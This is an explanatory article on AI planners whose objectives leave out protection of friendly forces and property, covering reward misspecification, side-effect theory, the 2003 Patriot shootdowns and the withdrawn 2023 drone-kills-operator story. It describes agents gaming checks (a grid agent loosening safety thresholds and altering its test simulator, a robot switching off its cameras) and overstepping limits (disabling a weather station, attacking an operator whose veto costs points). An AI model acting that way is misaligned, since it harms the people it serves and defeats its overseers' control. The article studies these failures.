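# AI planners whose objectives leave out the protection of friendly forces and property

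## What a planner's objective contains and what it can omit

An AI planner is a program that chooses a sequence of actions, or a rule for choosing actions, to score well on an objective people have given it. Planners route vehicles, schedule machines and steer robots. The objective can be a condition to bring about (the box stands at the far wall), a formula that awards points, or an instruction in ordinary words, and the planner uses it to rank plans. A human doing the same job would also follow many unstated rules without thinking about them, such as not driving over their own equipment or cutting the radio link their colleagues depend on. A planner follows such a rule only if someone wrote it in or the program can infer it. Otherwise, the highest-ranked plan can be one that damages the planner's own side, even though the search worked perfectly and no component failed.

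### States, actions and rewards

The standard model of planning under uncertainty is the Markov decision process, which dates from operations research in the 1950s. It has four parts. A state describes the situation at one moment, such as where the vehicles are, how much fuel they have, and what still works. An action is something the planner can do in that state. Transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state, which depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier events. A reward function assigns a score to each step.

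A trajectory is one complete run through the process, and its return is the sum of its rewards. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) writes the return of a trajectory τ as G(τ) = Σ R(s, a, s′), where s is the state, a the action and s′ the state that follows. A policy π is a rule that assigns actions, or probabilities of actions, to states. Its score is J(π) = E[G(τ)], the average return over all the trajectories it might produce, and the planner looks for the policy with the highest J. Knox and colleagues point out that even a perfect optimiser is only as good as the metric it optimises. Control engineers usually reverse the sign and minimise a cost, but the resulting cost function has the same gaps as the reward function.

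The reward hypothesis is the best-known case for expressing everything people care about as a single number. Abel and Herrmann (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a University of Edinburgh lecture, credit it to Richard Sutton and Michael Littman. It holds that one can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected total of one received number. If that is right, a reward function can include the safety of a radio mast, but the hypothesis doesn't guarantee that a particular designer remembered to include it. For driving, Knox and colleagues divide the designer's work into two jobs. The first is to identify and quantify every attribute that matters, such as progress, time, collisions, fuel, wear, the law, the passengers' experience and effects on people outside the car. The second is to combine them into one total. A designer can fail at either job, and the two failures look different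 in the written reward function.

### The relay stations

Suppose a planner has to choose how to carry out a mission, and its designers give it this score:

score = 100 × (probability of mission success) − (hours taken)

The model's reward function gives 100 points at the end of a successful run and subtracts 1 point for every hour the run takes. The planner's own side has radio relay stations in the area. The planner can choose from three plans.

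| Plan | Chance of success | Hours | Own relay stations lost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10 | none | 90 − 10 = 80 |
| B | 95% | 4 | two | 95 − 4 = 91 |
| C | 92% | 6 | one, with a 10% chance | 92 − 6 = 86 |

The planner picks B. Compared with A, B gains 5 points on success and 6 on time; compared with C, it gains 3 and 2. The column for stations plays no part in the arithmetic. One could write the score out in full as

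100 × (probability of success) − hours − w × (expected stations lost)

with expected losses of 0 for A, 2 for B and 0.1 for C, and then observe that w is zero. Leaving the term out and including it with a weight of zero produce the same ranking for any set of plans whatever. So the omission amounts to a price, and the price of a station is nothing.

The planner may still have excellent information about the stations. The state can record where each one stands, and the transition model can correctly predict that B will wreck two of them. That prediction has no effect on the reward, because the reward function gives the same points to two final states that differ only in whether the stations are standing or destroyed. B would still rank first if the planner had a better map or a faster computer.

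The stations could matter to this planner only if the mission depended on their signal. Wrecking them would then lower the chance of success, and B would score less. A planner protects an asset that its objective omits only to the extent that the asset helps its score, and only while it does. In the example, the 95% already includes anything the stations contribute to this mission. The score does not count their value to other units or their value next week.

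Given the three scores, the planner would pick B no matter how much the stations were worth to their owners. Whether B is the wrong plan depends on that worth, and a commander in a great hurry might gladly give up two of the stations.

### Friendly assets and omitted constraints

A friendly asset is a person, thing or service on the planner's own side, or an ally's, that the designers want kept intact. Examples include soldiers, passengers, vehicles, stored data, a communications service, and the operator who supervises the planner. A decoy built to be shot at is not a friendly asset, even if it is on the planner's side, because nobody wants it kept intact. A stranger's house is also excluded because it is not on the planner's side, though it may deserve protection on other grounds, and the same gap in an objective can lead a planner to destroy it.

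A planner's intended objective is everything its designers want, including what they did not write down. An omitted constraint is a limit that belongs to the intended objective but is missing from the stated one. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) give the standard illustration in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. A designer rewards a robot for moving a box across a room. A vase of water stands in the way, and the robot will probably knock it over because the reward covers only the box. They write that an objective that deals with one aspect of a large environment may "implicitly express indifference" about all the others. The designer should have formalised something closer to doing the task subject to common-sense constraints. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for learning agents, describes people as wanting a goal achieved "subject to implicit safety constraints".

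Whether a constraint was implicit is hard to judge after a loss, because almost anyone will then say that the stations were off limits all along. An investigator who accepts this too readily will find an omitted constraint behind every accident. A fairer test is whether the designers would have insisted on the limit if someone had asked them about the case beforehand. Sometimes the answer is obvious, as when the limit protects the crew's lives, and sometimes it isn't.

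Carelessness only partly explains why designers leave such things out. A designer who worries about the vase in advance can subtract points for breaking it, but a machine can do many other kinds of damage, and Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone could list and penalise them all. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) compares the difficulty to the frame problem, the old AI problem of specifying efficiently what an action does and does not change. It may be easy to reward a machine for making a widget, but each action along the way has many effects, and writing a penalty for every bad one is impractical.

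### Other ways to lose a relay station

If an investigator finds two stations destroyed after a mission, an omitted constraint would explain the destruction, but so would several other causes, each of which calls for a different fix.

| Cause of the loss | What the stated objective contains | What would have prevented the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted constraint | nothing about the asset | adding a term or a limit |
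| Weight too small | a term for the asset, worth too few points | raising the weight |
| Mistaken identity | protection for friendly assets | correct identification |
| Accepted loss | any of these; a responsible person knew and approved | a different human decision |
| Broken limit | an explicit limit | a system that keeps to the limit |

Self-driving cars provide a simple example of this omission. Knox and colleagues describe a reward that is based on progress towards the destination and leaves out the passenger's experience. A car optimizing this reward may accelerate and jerk hard because jolts don't lower its score, even though it could measure them.

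Driving research also shows that an objective can include a safety term but give it too little weight. Reward functions in this field commonly subtract something for a collision. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes one usual form as a negative number that the designer sets by hand, while other versions make the penalty grow with the speed of impact. The review adds that no standard, including the vehicle-safety standards ISO 26262 and SOTIF, defines safety in a way that designers could build a reward function on. Knox and colleagues tested published reward functions by comparing a trip in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it stays parked. Of the nine reward functions for which they could estimate both returns, seven gave the crash the higher score. For example, a car that earns 1 point per metre and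 loses 100 points for a crash would score 1,900 if it crashed after two kilometres, while a parked car would score 0.

They then measured the risk each reward function allows by finding the collision rate at which driving and staying parked score the same. Even the most cautious of the nine would score driving above staying parked for a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. One of the nine came from work on a racing video game, where real-world safety standards do not apply. Researchers may also be tempted to keep the collision penalty low during training, because a very large one can teach a learning system never to move. Still, where a reward function contains a collision penalty and ranks a crash above staying parked, the designer included the right attribute but gave it too little weight. A penalty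 of 1 point per station in the relay example would also be too small, because B would still lead C by 89 to 85.9.

Official records document cases of mistaken identity. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries, which combine a ground radar with missile launchers, shot down two aircraft from their own coalition. The batteries were deployed to stop ballistic missiles, and could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmitters. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reconstructs one of the losses. On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when its flight profile met the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The battery queried the aircraft's IFF (identification friend or foe), a device that answers a radio signal with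 a code, and received no reply. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, and the missile killed the pilot and the navigator.

The British inquiry found many contributory factors. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault unknown to its crew, most likely in the power supply. The battery had not loaded the codes for an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used, perhaps because its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States and it could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. The criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they were based on the many types available worldwide rather than the known threat from Iraq. Caplin (2004), the junior defence minister who informed Parliament, said the immediate cause was that the battery, following its self-defence rules, misidentified the aircraft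 as a hostile missile.

Fox News, in *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*, identified the other aircraft shot down by Patriot as an American fighter. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted three aircrew killed in the two shootdowns. It also described an incident in which a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile site. The board considered Patriot's defence against ballistic missiles a substantial success, with all nine threatening missiles engaged. A report from the U.S. Army Research Laboratory put the fratricide rate at 18% of engagements, which matches two friendly aircraft out of eleven engagements when the nine missiles are included.

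Patriot's procedures did contain a protection for friendly aircraft, so this was not a case of an omitted constraint. According to the Ministry of Defence, a reply from the encrypted IFF would have prevented both the classification and the engagement. The one false fact was that the object on the radar was a missile, and without it the crew would have had no reason to fire. In plan B, the planner would wreck the stations even if it were given every true fact about who owns them. The comparison is limited because a Patriot battery did not search for a plan. Software classified radar tracks, and people decided to launch. But the same test applies to planners, which is whether correcting the false facts would have prevented the harm.

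The distinction is less clear at the design stage, when someone chose how broad the criteria should be. Broader criteria catch more missiles but endanger more friendly aircraft, so the choice implicitly weights each kind of error. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter. The Defense Science Board made a related complaint about the operating protocol, which was largely automatic. Heavy missile attacks would require that, but this war had some 41,000 coalition sorties and nine ballistic missile engagements, or more than 4,000 sorties per engagement. The loss of the Tornado can therefore be read both as mistaken identity when the missile was fired and as the result of a design that gave too little weight to friendly aircraft. The official findings establish the first reading, while the second is an interpretation that the inquiry's criticism of the criteria partly supports.

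Accepting a loss can lead to the same damage as omitting it from the objective. Suppose a commander sees the three plans, with the column for stations included, judges that speed matters more, and approves B. The mission destroys the same two stations, but the cause is now a human judgement, which may be good or bad. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) give the nearest published treatment in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*. They discuss an autonomous car that splashes pedestrians when it drives through puddles. If every road to the destination has puddles, the car cannot arrive without the risk of splashing someone, and users who learn this may accept the car as it is. They argue that the system's objective cannot then be said to conflict with its users' values. Their condition is stricter than the commander's, because it concerns unavoidable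 effects, and plan A would have spared both stations. Still, both the commander and the car's users know about the possible harm beforehand, whereas an operator who saw only the figures 80, 91 and 86 and approved the highest has not accepted the loss of any relay stations.

A system can also break a limit that its designers did state. Suppose the objective forbids any plan that wrecks a station. The planner selects A, and the vehicles flatten a station because the map placed it two kilometres from its true position. Restating the rule would not help, because the error is in the map. Amodei and colleagues describe a class of such failures, in which the formal objective is correct and the system would behave properly with perfect information, but it acts on poor training data or on a model too simple for the task. Their examples use a fictional cleaning robot, which might put a wet mop into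 an electrical outlet while experimenting with ways of mopping, or carry habits it learned in an office onto a factory floor. In the Tornado case, by contrast, the Patriot crew complied with the rules of engagement in force, and the inquiry faulted the rules themselves for being too weak to keep a friendly aircraft safe.

### Where the published classifications put the omission

Researchers have classified failures of AI objectives in several ways, mostly without considering the distinction between friendly and enemy forces. The omission of a constraint protecting friendly forces and property fits some of these schemes better than others.

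Amodei and colleagues sort accidents by where in the design process they originate. The designer may have written the wrong objective, may have the right one but no practical way to evaluate it often, or may have the right one and a system that learns badly. They divide wrong objectives into two kinds. With negative side effects, the objective omits parts of the environment that are harmful to change. With reward hacking, the system can score well without doing what the designer intended, as when a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess switches off its cameras. The relay stations case falls under negative side effects, because Plan B does achieve the mission 95% of the time and doesn't rely on a trick to score well.

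The concept of a side effect fits this omission well but not exactly. Designers may know that relay stations matter and still leave them out of the training score because assessing damage after every simulated run takes too long. Amodei and colleagues mention this case in their discussion of oversight, where the full objective penalises a side effect that a quicker approximation omits. A larger difficulty is that "side effect" refers to the environment in general. A military mission may exist to change the environment a great deal, and a general aversion to change would treat the enemy's bridge and one's own relay station alike. Amodei and colleagues concede that avoiding side effects is a stand-in for avoiding harm to others' interests. *Be Considerate* (2021) takes up that remark and argues that a safe agent should consider how its actions affect the wellbeing and agency of others around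 it. This comes closer to protecting friendly forces, but those others include the adversary, and a relay station would count only through the people who use it.

Saisubramanian and colleagues define negative side effects as undesired effects that occur in addition to the intended ones when a system operates in the open world. They describe each effect by seven properties: its severity, reversibility, avoidability and frequency, whether it is certain or a matter of chance, whether the system can observe it, and whether it prevents the task from being completed. Plan B's losses are avoidable and certain, do not prevent the task from being completed, and can be reversed if someone rebuilds the stations. Plan C's possible loss differs mainly in being a matter of chance. These properties are useful for describing damage and choosing a remedy, but none of them is the cause. One of their examples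 is a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that locked onto a sleeping woman's hair after mistaking it for dust. The Patriot made the same kind of identification error, yet the vacuum cleaner is in the same category as the splashing car, whose designers did not take pedestrians' clothes into account.

They also attribute side effects to the system's incomplete knowledge. That is accurate for the vacuum cleaner. For the car, it confuses predicting an effect with penalizing it, since a model can predict the splash exactly and still assign it no penalty. They come close to making this distinction when they note that a robot may observe a scratch it has made on a wall without any information that the scratch is undesirable.

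In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) train agents on nine deliberately flawed rewards and classify the flaws by how the stated reward differs from the true one. In misweighting, the two rewards cover the same considerations but give them different relative importance. An ontological misspecification uses different considerations to capture the same concept, as when a traffic planner maximises average speed instead of minimising commuting time. A scope misspecification measures the right thing over too small an area or period, as when a city monitors congestion only on its highways and so pushes it onto local streets. In the relay station example, deducting 1 point for a station worth far more is misweighting. Judging the stations' condition by the volume of radio traffic would be an ontological misspecification, and counting only the stations inside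 the mission area would be a scope misspecification.

A score with no term for stations does not clearly fit any of these classes. Pan and colleagues face the same problem in their simulated epidemic, where the true reward balances health, economic and political costs and the flawed one ignores political cost. They classify this flaw as ontological, which is odd by their own definition, because the flawed reward omits political cost rather than measuring it another way. Misweighting with a weight of zero is closer mathematically, but the definition of misweighting requires both rewards to cover the same considerations. One could defend their choice by treating "good epidemic policy" as the single concept that the shorter list of considerations captures badly. But then the class would include any change to the list of terms. The paper's table suggests that it does, since it also lists an Atari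 game reward that adds a penalty for shooting as ontological.

Knox and colleagues' eight sanity checks for reward functions include one for missing attributes, which is the closest match to this problem. They include it because a reward function gives no weight to outcomes it leaves out. Failing this check is only a warning, whereas a reward function that scores a crash above a parked car fails a check that identifies a definite flaw. That stronger check could also expose the omission of the relay stations. If plan B scores higher than plan A but everyone who owns a station prefers A, the score is wrong. But someone has to think of the stations in order to choose that pair of plans.

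## Why optimisation damages what the objective leaves out

Plan B beat the other two relay station plans because of the particular numbers in the table. If the route through the stations had been slower than the route around them, plan A would have come first, and the missing term would have made no difference. The argument that a gap in the objective leads to damage therefore needs four premises:

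1. The stated objective gives no weight to some friendly asset.
2. The asset takes up a resource the goal could use, or stands in the goal's way.
3. The planner can affect the asset.
4. The planner searches well enough to find the gain from sacrificing it.

If all four are true, the planner picks a plan that sacrifices at least part of the asset, because some such plan scores higher than every plan that leaves the asset intact.

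### Objections to the premises

Recent progress in language models has weakened the case that designers must leave something out of the objective. *Alignment is proven tractable* (2026), a post on the web forum LessWrong, argues that people can now convey to a computer what their words mean and what they prefer, which they could not do ten years earlier. If a planner had learned its owners' preferences this way, its objective would not need to mention relay stations.

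In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give a reason to doubt that anyone can tell an agent enough about what they want. In their model, a designer sends the agent a message describing what the designer wants, and the agent maximises a reward function it builds from that message. They prove a lower limit on how much information the message must carry for the result to be safe. The limit is roughly the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the message must list. The message must list many because the agent won't be able to reach most of them. For a software agent that runs an electricity grid, they suggest terabytes for one outcome and a list of millions or billions of outcomes.

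The proof assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping outcomes into clusters of equal value. They argue that the limit can stay just as high, but their argument requires every outcome in a cluster to be equally attainable. A rule such as "leave our own equipment standing" covers a vast number of outcomes in five words, so friendly assets seem an easier case than human preferences as a whole. *From barriers to alignment to the first formal corrigibility*, a LessWrong summary of two papers for the AAAI 2026 conference, also suggests that some objectives are easier to align to than human values as a whole. One paper gives lower bounds that make alignment to "all human values" intractable. The other places corrigibility, roughly a system's readiness to accept correction, in a small group of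 objectives to which the main bound does not apply.

Designers can protect any asset that they or a language model think of, but only if they include its protection in the score the planner maximises. A route optimiser that adds up only hours and success probabilities gives no weight to relay stations, even if a language model would have listed them as worth protecting.

Many friendly assets also take nothing from the mission. A fuel depot fifty kilometres off the route does not delay the mission, and wrecking it would earn the planner no points, so the objection holds for such assets. But competition is often less visible than an obstacle on the route. Guarding a depot uses crews and keeping a radio link open uses bandwidth, so distant assets can still compete with the mission for resources. Even when the planner would gain nothing by damaging an asset, its objective gives it no reason to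 spare the asset. If two routes take equally long and one runs through the depot, an arbitrary tie-breaking rule decides whether the depot survives.

A program that only schedules lorries cannot knock down a mast, but it can affect the mast indirectly, for instance by sending no fuel to its generator. Restricting a planner's access works to the extent that someone has traced these indirect routes. Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, grants that a lack of control can prevent this kind of failure but thinks it unwise to count on that lack of control lasting.

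The search may also be too weak to find the harmful plan. Marklund and colleagues stress that under their conditions random or simple behaviour is safe and that catastrophe requires competence. Their grid agent would struggle even to get a software change accepted if it acted at random. But how much competence the harm requires depends on how hard the gain is to find. Plan B is in a table with only three rows, so anyone could find it by hand.

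### Mission progress and friendly stock

Suppose mission progress m and friendly stock f (vehicles, fuel, spare parts) share 10 units of resources, so m + f cannot exceed 10. The designers actually value √m + √f, so each further unit of either is worth less to them than the one before. The stated objective is m alone. Researchers call a stated objective that stands in for the intended one a proxy.

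| Mission progress m | Friendly stock f | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 4.38 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 7 | 3 | 7 | 4.38 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.16 |

The planner starts in the top row and converts stock into progress until none is left. Up to m = 5, the owners gain from every step, and a tester who saw only those steps would conclude that m is a good objective. After that, each step is a net loss for them. The last unit converted adds 0.16 to the true value through mission progress and subtracts 1.00 through lost stock.

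*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models with people's ratings, describes over-optimisation as pushing the proxy so that the true objective "get[s] better, then get[s] worse". *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the term for the regime in which more proxy reward strictly lowers true reward. That regime begins here at m = 5, but the owners become worse off than at the start only when m passes 9.

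### The theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that this pattern is general under certain assumptions. They describe the world by L numbers, called attributes, each measuring something a human wants more of. The human's utility U is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. Resources are limited, so a state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the cost function C is also continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. Each attribute has a minimum possible value.

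The human gives a robot a proxy that depends on only J of the L attributes and strictly increases in each of those J. The robot then changes the world gradually through feasible states. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that it optimises completely, so that the proxy eventually reaches or approaches its highest feasible value, but they assume nothing else about the path the robot takes.

Their first result is that if the process settles at a final state, every attribute the proxy omits has reached its floor. Suppose the final state still contains friendly stock above the floor, and the proxy omits stock. Removing a little of that stock leaves the proxy score unchanged and frees resources to slightly raise an attribute the proxy includes. This exchange raises the score, so the supposed final state was not the best one for the proxy. In the table, the same exchange improves every row except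 the last.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that this result alone does not show that anything has gone wrong, since the human might not mind. Their main theorem gives a condition under which the human does mind: for every utility level u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or worse than u. Under this condition, completely optimising any increasing proxy that omits an attribute eventually brings utility down to u or below, however low u is, provided an omitted attribute has a low enough minimum value. The condition is also necessary, since without compactness this guarantee fails for some proxy.

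The proof reuses the exchange. Among the states worth at least some chosen level u, compactness ensures that one, s*, has the highest proxy score. If the floor permits it, slightly reducing an unmentioned attribute of s* and slightly increasing a mentioned one gives a feasible state with a higher score. Any state that outscores s* must be worth less than u, because s* has the highest score among the states worth u or more. A robot that optimises completely will eventually outscore s* and so reach a state worth less than u.

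Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designer values the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The highest possible total is 20, with each attribute at 5. When the system optimises only ad revenue and engagement quality, the total rises, levels off and then falls. Optimising any other pair also ends in a loss. If the two omitted attributes finish at zero, the total is about 14.1.

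Diminishing returns usually cause the reversal. A trade between attributes that raises utility at first stops raising it as the returns shrink. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as the utility gained per unit of cost when the attribute grows a little. If each attribute's sensitivity depends only on its own level and shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows, then compactness holds, given one mild condition on costs.

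### Floors, starting points and wrong weights

The theorem needs at least one omitted attribute with a low minimum value. Friendly forces often don't meet this condition, because a unit can't lose more vehicles than it has. In the worked case the worst final value is 3.16, so the claim that losses become arbitrarily large does not apply. Neth makes this objection and adds that compactness excludes any utility function with a worst possible level, even though proxies can clearly fail when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

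Neth proposes two conditions in place of compactness. Minimal Balance holds when, in every best feasible state, some attribute the proxy omits is above its minimum value. Maximising the proxy then fails to reach a best state. Actual Balance is stronger. It holds when some omitted attribute is currently above its minimum, and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the current state. Maximising the proxy then leads to a worse state than doing nothing.

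The worked case meets both conditions if it starts at m = 1 and f = 9. If the owners instead start with m = 1, f = 4 and five idle units, their starting value is 3.00. The planner again finishes at m = 10 and f = 0, which leaves the owners slightly better off at 3.16 even though it has used up their entire stock, but they could have reached 4.47. For friendly forces, this account is more useful than a theorem about unlimited losses because it takes in how well things stood before the planner started.

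Adding the missing asset to the objective does not guarantee its protection either. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study agents whose value function rises with every attribute the humans care about but trades them off at different rates than the humans would. Such an agent ends up at a state where nobody can raise one attribute without lowering another. Cross and colleagues prove that for every such state, including the one the humans like least, some value function of this kind leads there. They make no claim about how likely training is to produce such a function.

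Suppose the score in the worked case is m + 0.9f, which values a unit of stock at nine-tenths of a unit of progress. Each unit moved from stock to mission still gains 0.1, so the planner again finishes with no stock. With m + 1.1f, it puts everything into stock and the mission never starts. A constant number of points per unit cannot express the owners' wish for some of each. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) contains a related warning about rewarding something that is useful only as a step towards the real goal. In its main example, even a small reward for reaching that step can make staying there the agent's best option.

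### Harm as a by-product and harm as a means

A planner can damage an asset because the asset is in the way, or because the score rises once the asset is gone. If the score would drop were the asset to survive while the rest of the plan went ahead, the damage was a means to a higher score. If the score would stay the same, the damage was a by-product. For example, when vehicles flatten a relay station on the shortest road, the damage is a by-product, because they would still arrive on time and the score would not change if the station were somehow intact after they passed.

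A planner needs very little information to cause harm as a by-product. Its plan can wreck the station even if its map shows flat ground there. To use harm as a means, the planner has to predict how the asset affects the score.

For example, a planner might schedule ten supply flights a day and earn 10 points for each departure. A friendly weather station issues warnings that ground three of the ten on an average day. Disabling the station would take as much effort as one flight, leaving nine. If the planner's model includes the link between the station's warnings and the groundings, it predicts nine departures and 90 points without the station, against 70 with it. If the model assumes that 30% of flights are grounded whatever happens to the station, it predicts 6.3 departures and 63 points without the station, so the planner leaves it alone. The planner therefore chooses the worse plan when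 its model is more complete. A system that learns by trial and error could also learn to disable the station without an explicit model, but only if the station stops issuing warnings in some of its trials and more flights leave.

Marklund and colleagues describe a hypothetical case of this kind, in which a power-grid agent is rewarded for keeping power cuts low and for having its software pass periodic simulation tests. Most cuts come from protective shutdowns, triggered when sensor readings cross a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. There are fewer power cuts because the protection is gone, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. A human operator whose veto lowers the planner's score can be in the same position as the weather station.

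The right remedy depends on whether the damage is a side effect or the source of the gain. A second road of equal length lets the vehicles spare the relay station without lowering the score. But no alternative flight path would remove the incentive to silence the weather station, because silencing it raises the score.

### When optimisation does no such harm

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that stronger optimisation does not always reduce the target, and that the result depends on the measure, the feasible choices and the environment. Optimisation is harmless, for example, when the owners would make the same trade themselves at every stage. Adapting an example of Neth's, suppose 5 units are divided between mission progress and stock, and the owners value progress at 2 per unit and stock at 1. A planner that maximises progress uses all the stock, as the owners would. If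 the mission and the stock draw on separate resources, the planner gains nothing by using the stock.

Limited search can also help. In the worked case, stopping anywhere between m = 1 and m = 9 leaves the owners better off than at the start. Marklund and colleagues prove a general result they call Goldilocks' law. Unless all policies chosen without information are equally good, some proxy optimised to some limited degree beats the best of them, however little the designer communicates. The law does not specify how much optimisation is best.

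Cross and colleagues recommend quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer chooses at random from the best-scoring fraction of actions instead of taking the best one. Suppose the plans are m = 1 to 10, with the rest going to stock, and a quantilizer draws from the top half. Its average true value is about 4.05, compared with 3.16 for a full maximiser, but one time in five it still picks m = 10, which leaves nothing for stock.

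An objective can also be to reach a sufficient amount of progress rather than as much as possible. If the goal is to reach m = 5 and the planner halts there, five units of stock survive. Such a goal breaks the theorem's assumption that the proxy always increases. But m = 10 and f = 0 would also meet the goal, so the stock survives only because the planner halts. When the outcome is uncertain, a planner that maximises the probability of reaching 5 may keep converting stock into progress, because each extra unit makes success slightly more likely. The designer would have to set a sufficient probability as well as a sufficient amount. Even then, all three relay station plans would meet "at least 90% success within 12 hours", including the one that loses two stations.

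Trade-offs are only one reason a proxy can fail. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) examines how error in the proxy as a measure of the goal affects a system that selects only the outcomes with the highest measured scores. The effect depends on how often the error takes extreme values compared with the goal. As extreme errors become more common, strong selection first becomes useless, because the top scores no longer indicate better outcomes. When extreme errors are more common still, selection becomes harmful, and the expected value of the goal falls as selection tightens.

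### Limiting impact and updating the objective

The simpler of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's two remedies is to forbid the robot from changing any attribute the objective doesn't mention. If the proxy weighs the mentioned attributes as the human does, every gain in the proxy is then a real gain. In the worked case with five idle units, holding stock at 4 lets progress rise to 6, and the true value rises from 3.00 to 4.45, close to the best possible. If the owners start at m = 1 and f = 9, with nothing idle, the rule leaves the planner unable to do anything. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that it is hard to make a robot hold a large and unknown set of attributes constant. Designers of impact measures, which penalise change in general, have to work around that difficulty.

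The other remedy is to update the objective at regular intervals. The human gives the robot an objective made up of the attributes that currently have the highest sensitivity, lets it work for a while, and then revises the list or switches the robot off. At m = 1 and f = 9 the sensitivities are 0.50 for progress and 0.17 for stock, so progress is the right proxy. At m = 5 they are equal and the human should stop the robot. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure improves utility at each stage if the robot changes the world slowly relative to the reviews and does not waste resources. Without the second condition, a robot could destroy a great deal of stock for a tiny gain in progress, and the best guaranteed result would come from switching it off at once. In the worked case, an operator who reviews after every unit can stop the robot at m = 5, while one who waits for nine units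 finds the stock gone.

They also combine the remedies. At each stage, the robot may trade only the most sensitive attribute against the least sensitive one and must leave the rest unchanged. This process converges to the best feasible state. Marklund and colleagues also recommend continual updating, since their negative result concerns an objective that the designer fixes in advance. They suggest the agent could receive feedback as it acts, ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and learn from the environment what the designer wants.

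Neth objects to updating by sensitivity because calculating sensitivities requires measuring every attribute and the true utility, and people use proxies because they cannot do that. The objection is weaker for vehicles and relay stations, which an owner can count, than for an ally's trust. But even for countable assets, the owner needs to know how much one more is worth. Revising the objective afterwards also cannot undo losses such as the death of a crew.

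Neth suggests a less demanding approach, which is to optimise the best available proxy, stop when things start to get worse, and try to build a better proxy. People need only a sense of whether true utility is rising or falling, and a system they can switch off. But the harm may appear late, and it may have other causes. In a conflict, the enemy also destroys friendly forces and property, so a commander who sees the total shrinking cannot tell from that alone whether the planner is responsible.

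## The 2023 story of a drone that killed its operator

In the best-known story of a planner attacking its own side, a drone kills its operator because the operator's vetoes reduce its score. A US Air Force colonel told the story in London in May 2023 as the result of a simulation. Soon after it spread, the Air Force denied it and the colonel withdrew it, though he still called the outcome plausible. There is no event to examine, but anyone can check the claim of plausibility because it rests on simple arithmetic about points.

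### From the talk to the correction

Colonel Tucker "Cinco" Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at the Royal Aeronautical Society's Future Combat Air and Space Capabilities Summit, held in London on 23 and 24 May 2023. He was an experimental test pilot and commanded the 96th Operations Group at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, a centre for testing autonomous aircraft. He would probably have known if the Air Force had run such a simulation.

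Robinson and Bridgewater, the editors of the society's magazine, wrote its own account of the summit, *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*. They covered his talk under the heading "AI – is Skynet here already?", after the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films. In their account, a drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile (SAM) sites, and a human gave the final go or no-go. The drone earned points for destroying the sites. When the operator refused permission, it attacked the operator. The trainers then taught it that it would lose points for killing the operator, and it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

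Robinson and Bridgewater called this "one simulated test", which could have been their misunderstanding. But they also quoted Hamilton as saying "We were training it in simulation".

The passage was deep in a long article about fighters, satellites and procurement, and it reached a wide audience only on Thursday 1 June, about a week after the talk. *It looks like the machines are already taking over* (2023), an item from the radio station 98.7 The River, credits the Twitter user Armand Domalewski with picking it out. The blogger Willison (2023) quoted it the same day. According to Channel 4, an article on Vice drew tens of thousands of social media interactions within hours that evening, and Insider and Fox News ran similar headlines. The Guardian (2023) opened with a "virtual test staged by the US military" and put the Air Force's denial at the end.

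That denial came from Ann Stefanek, an Air Force spokesperson, who told Insider that the service had not conducted any such simulation. She added that the colonel's comments appeared to have been "taken out of context" and were "meant to be anecdotal". According to the update notes in Vice's *AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test* (2023), the editors changed the story and headline at 12:55 a.m. on 2 June because of the Air Force's denial, and again at 7:30 a.m. because of a statement from the society.

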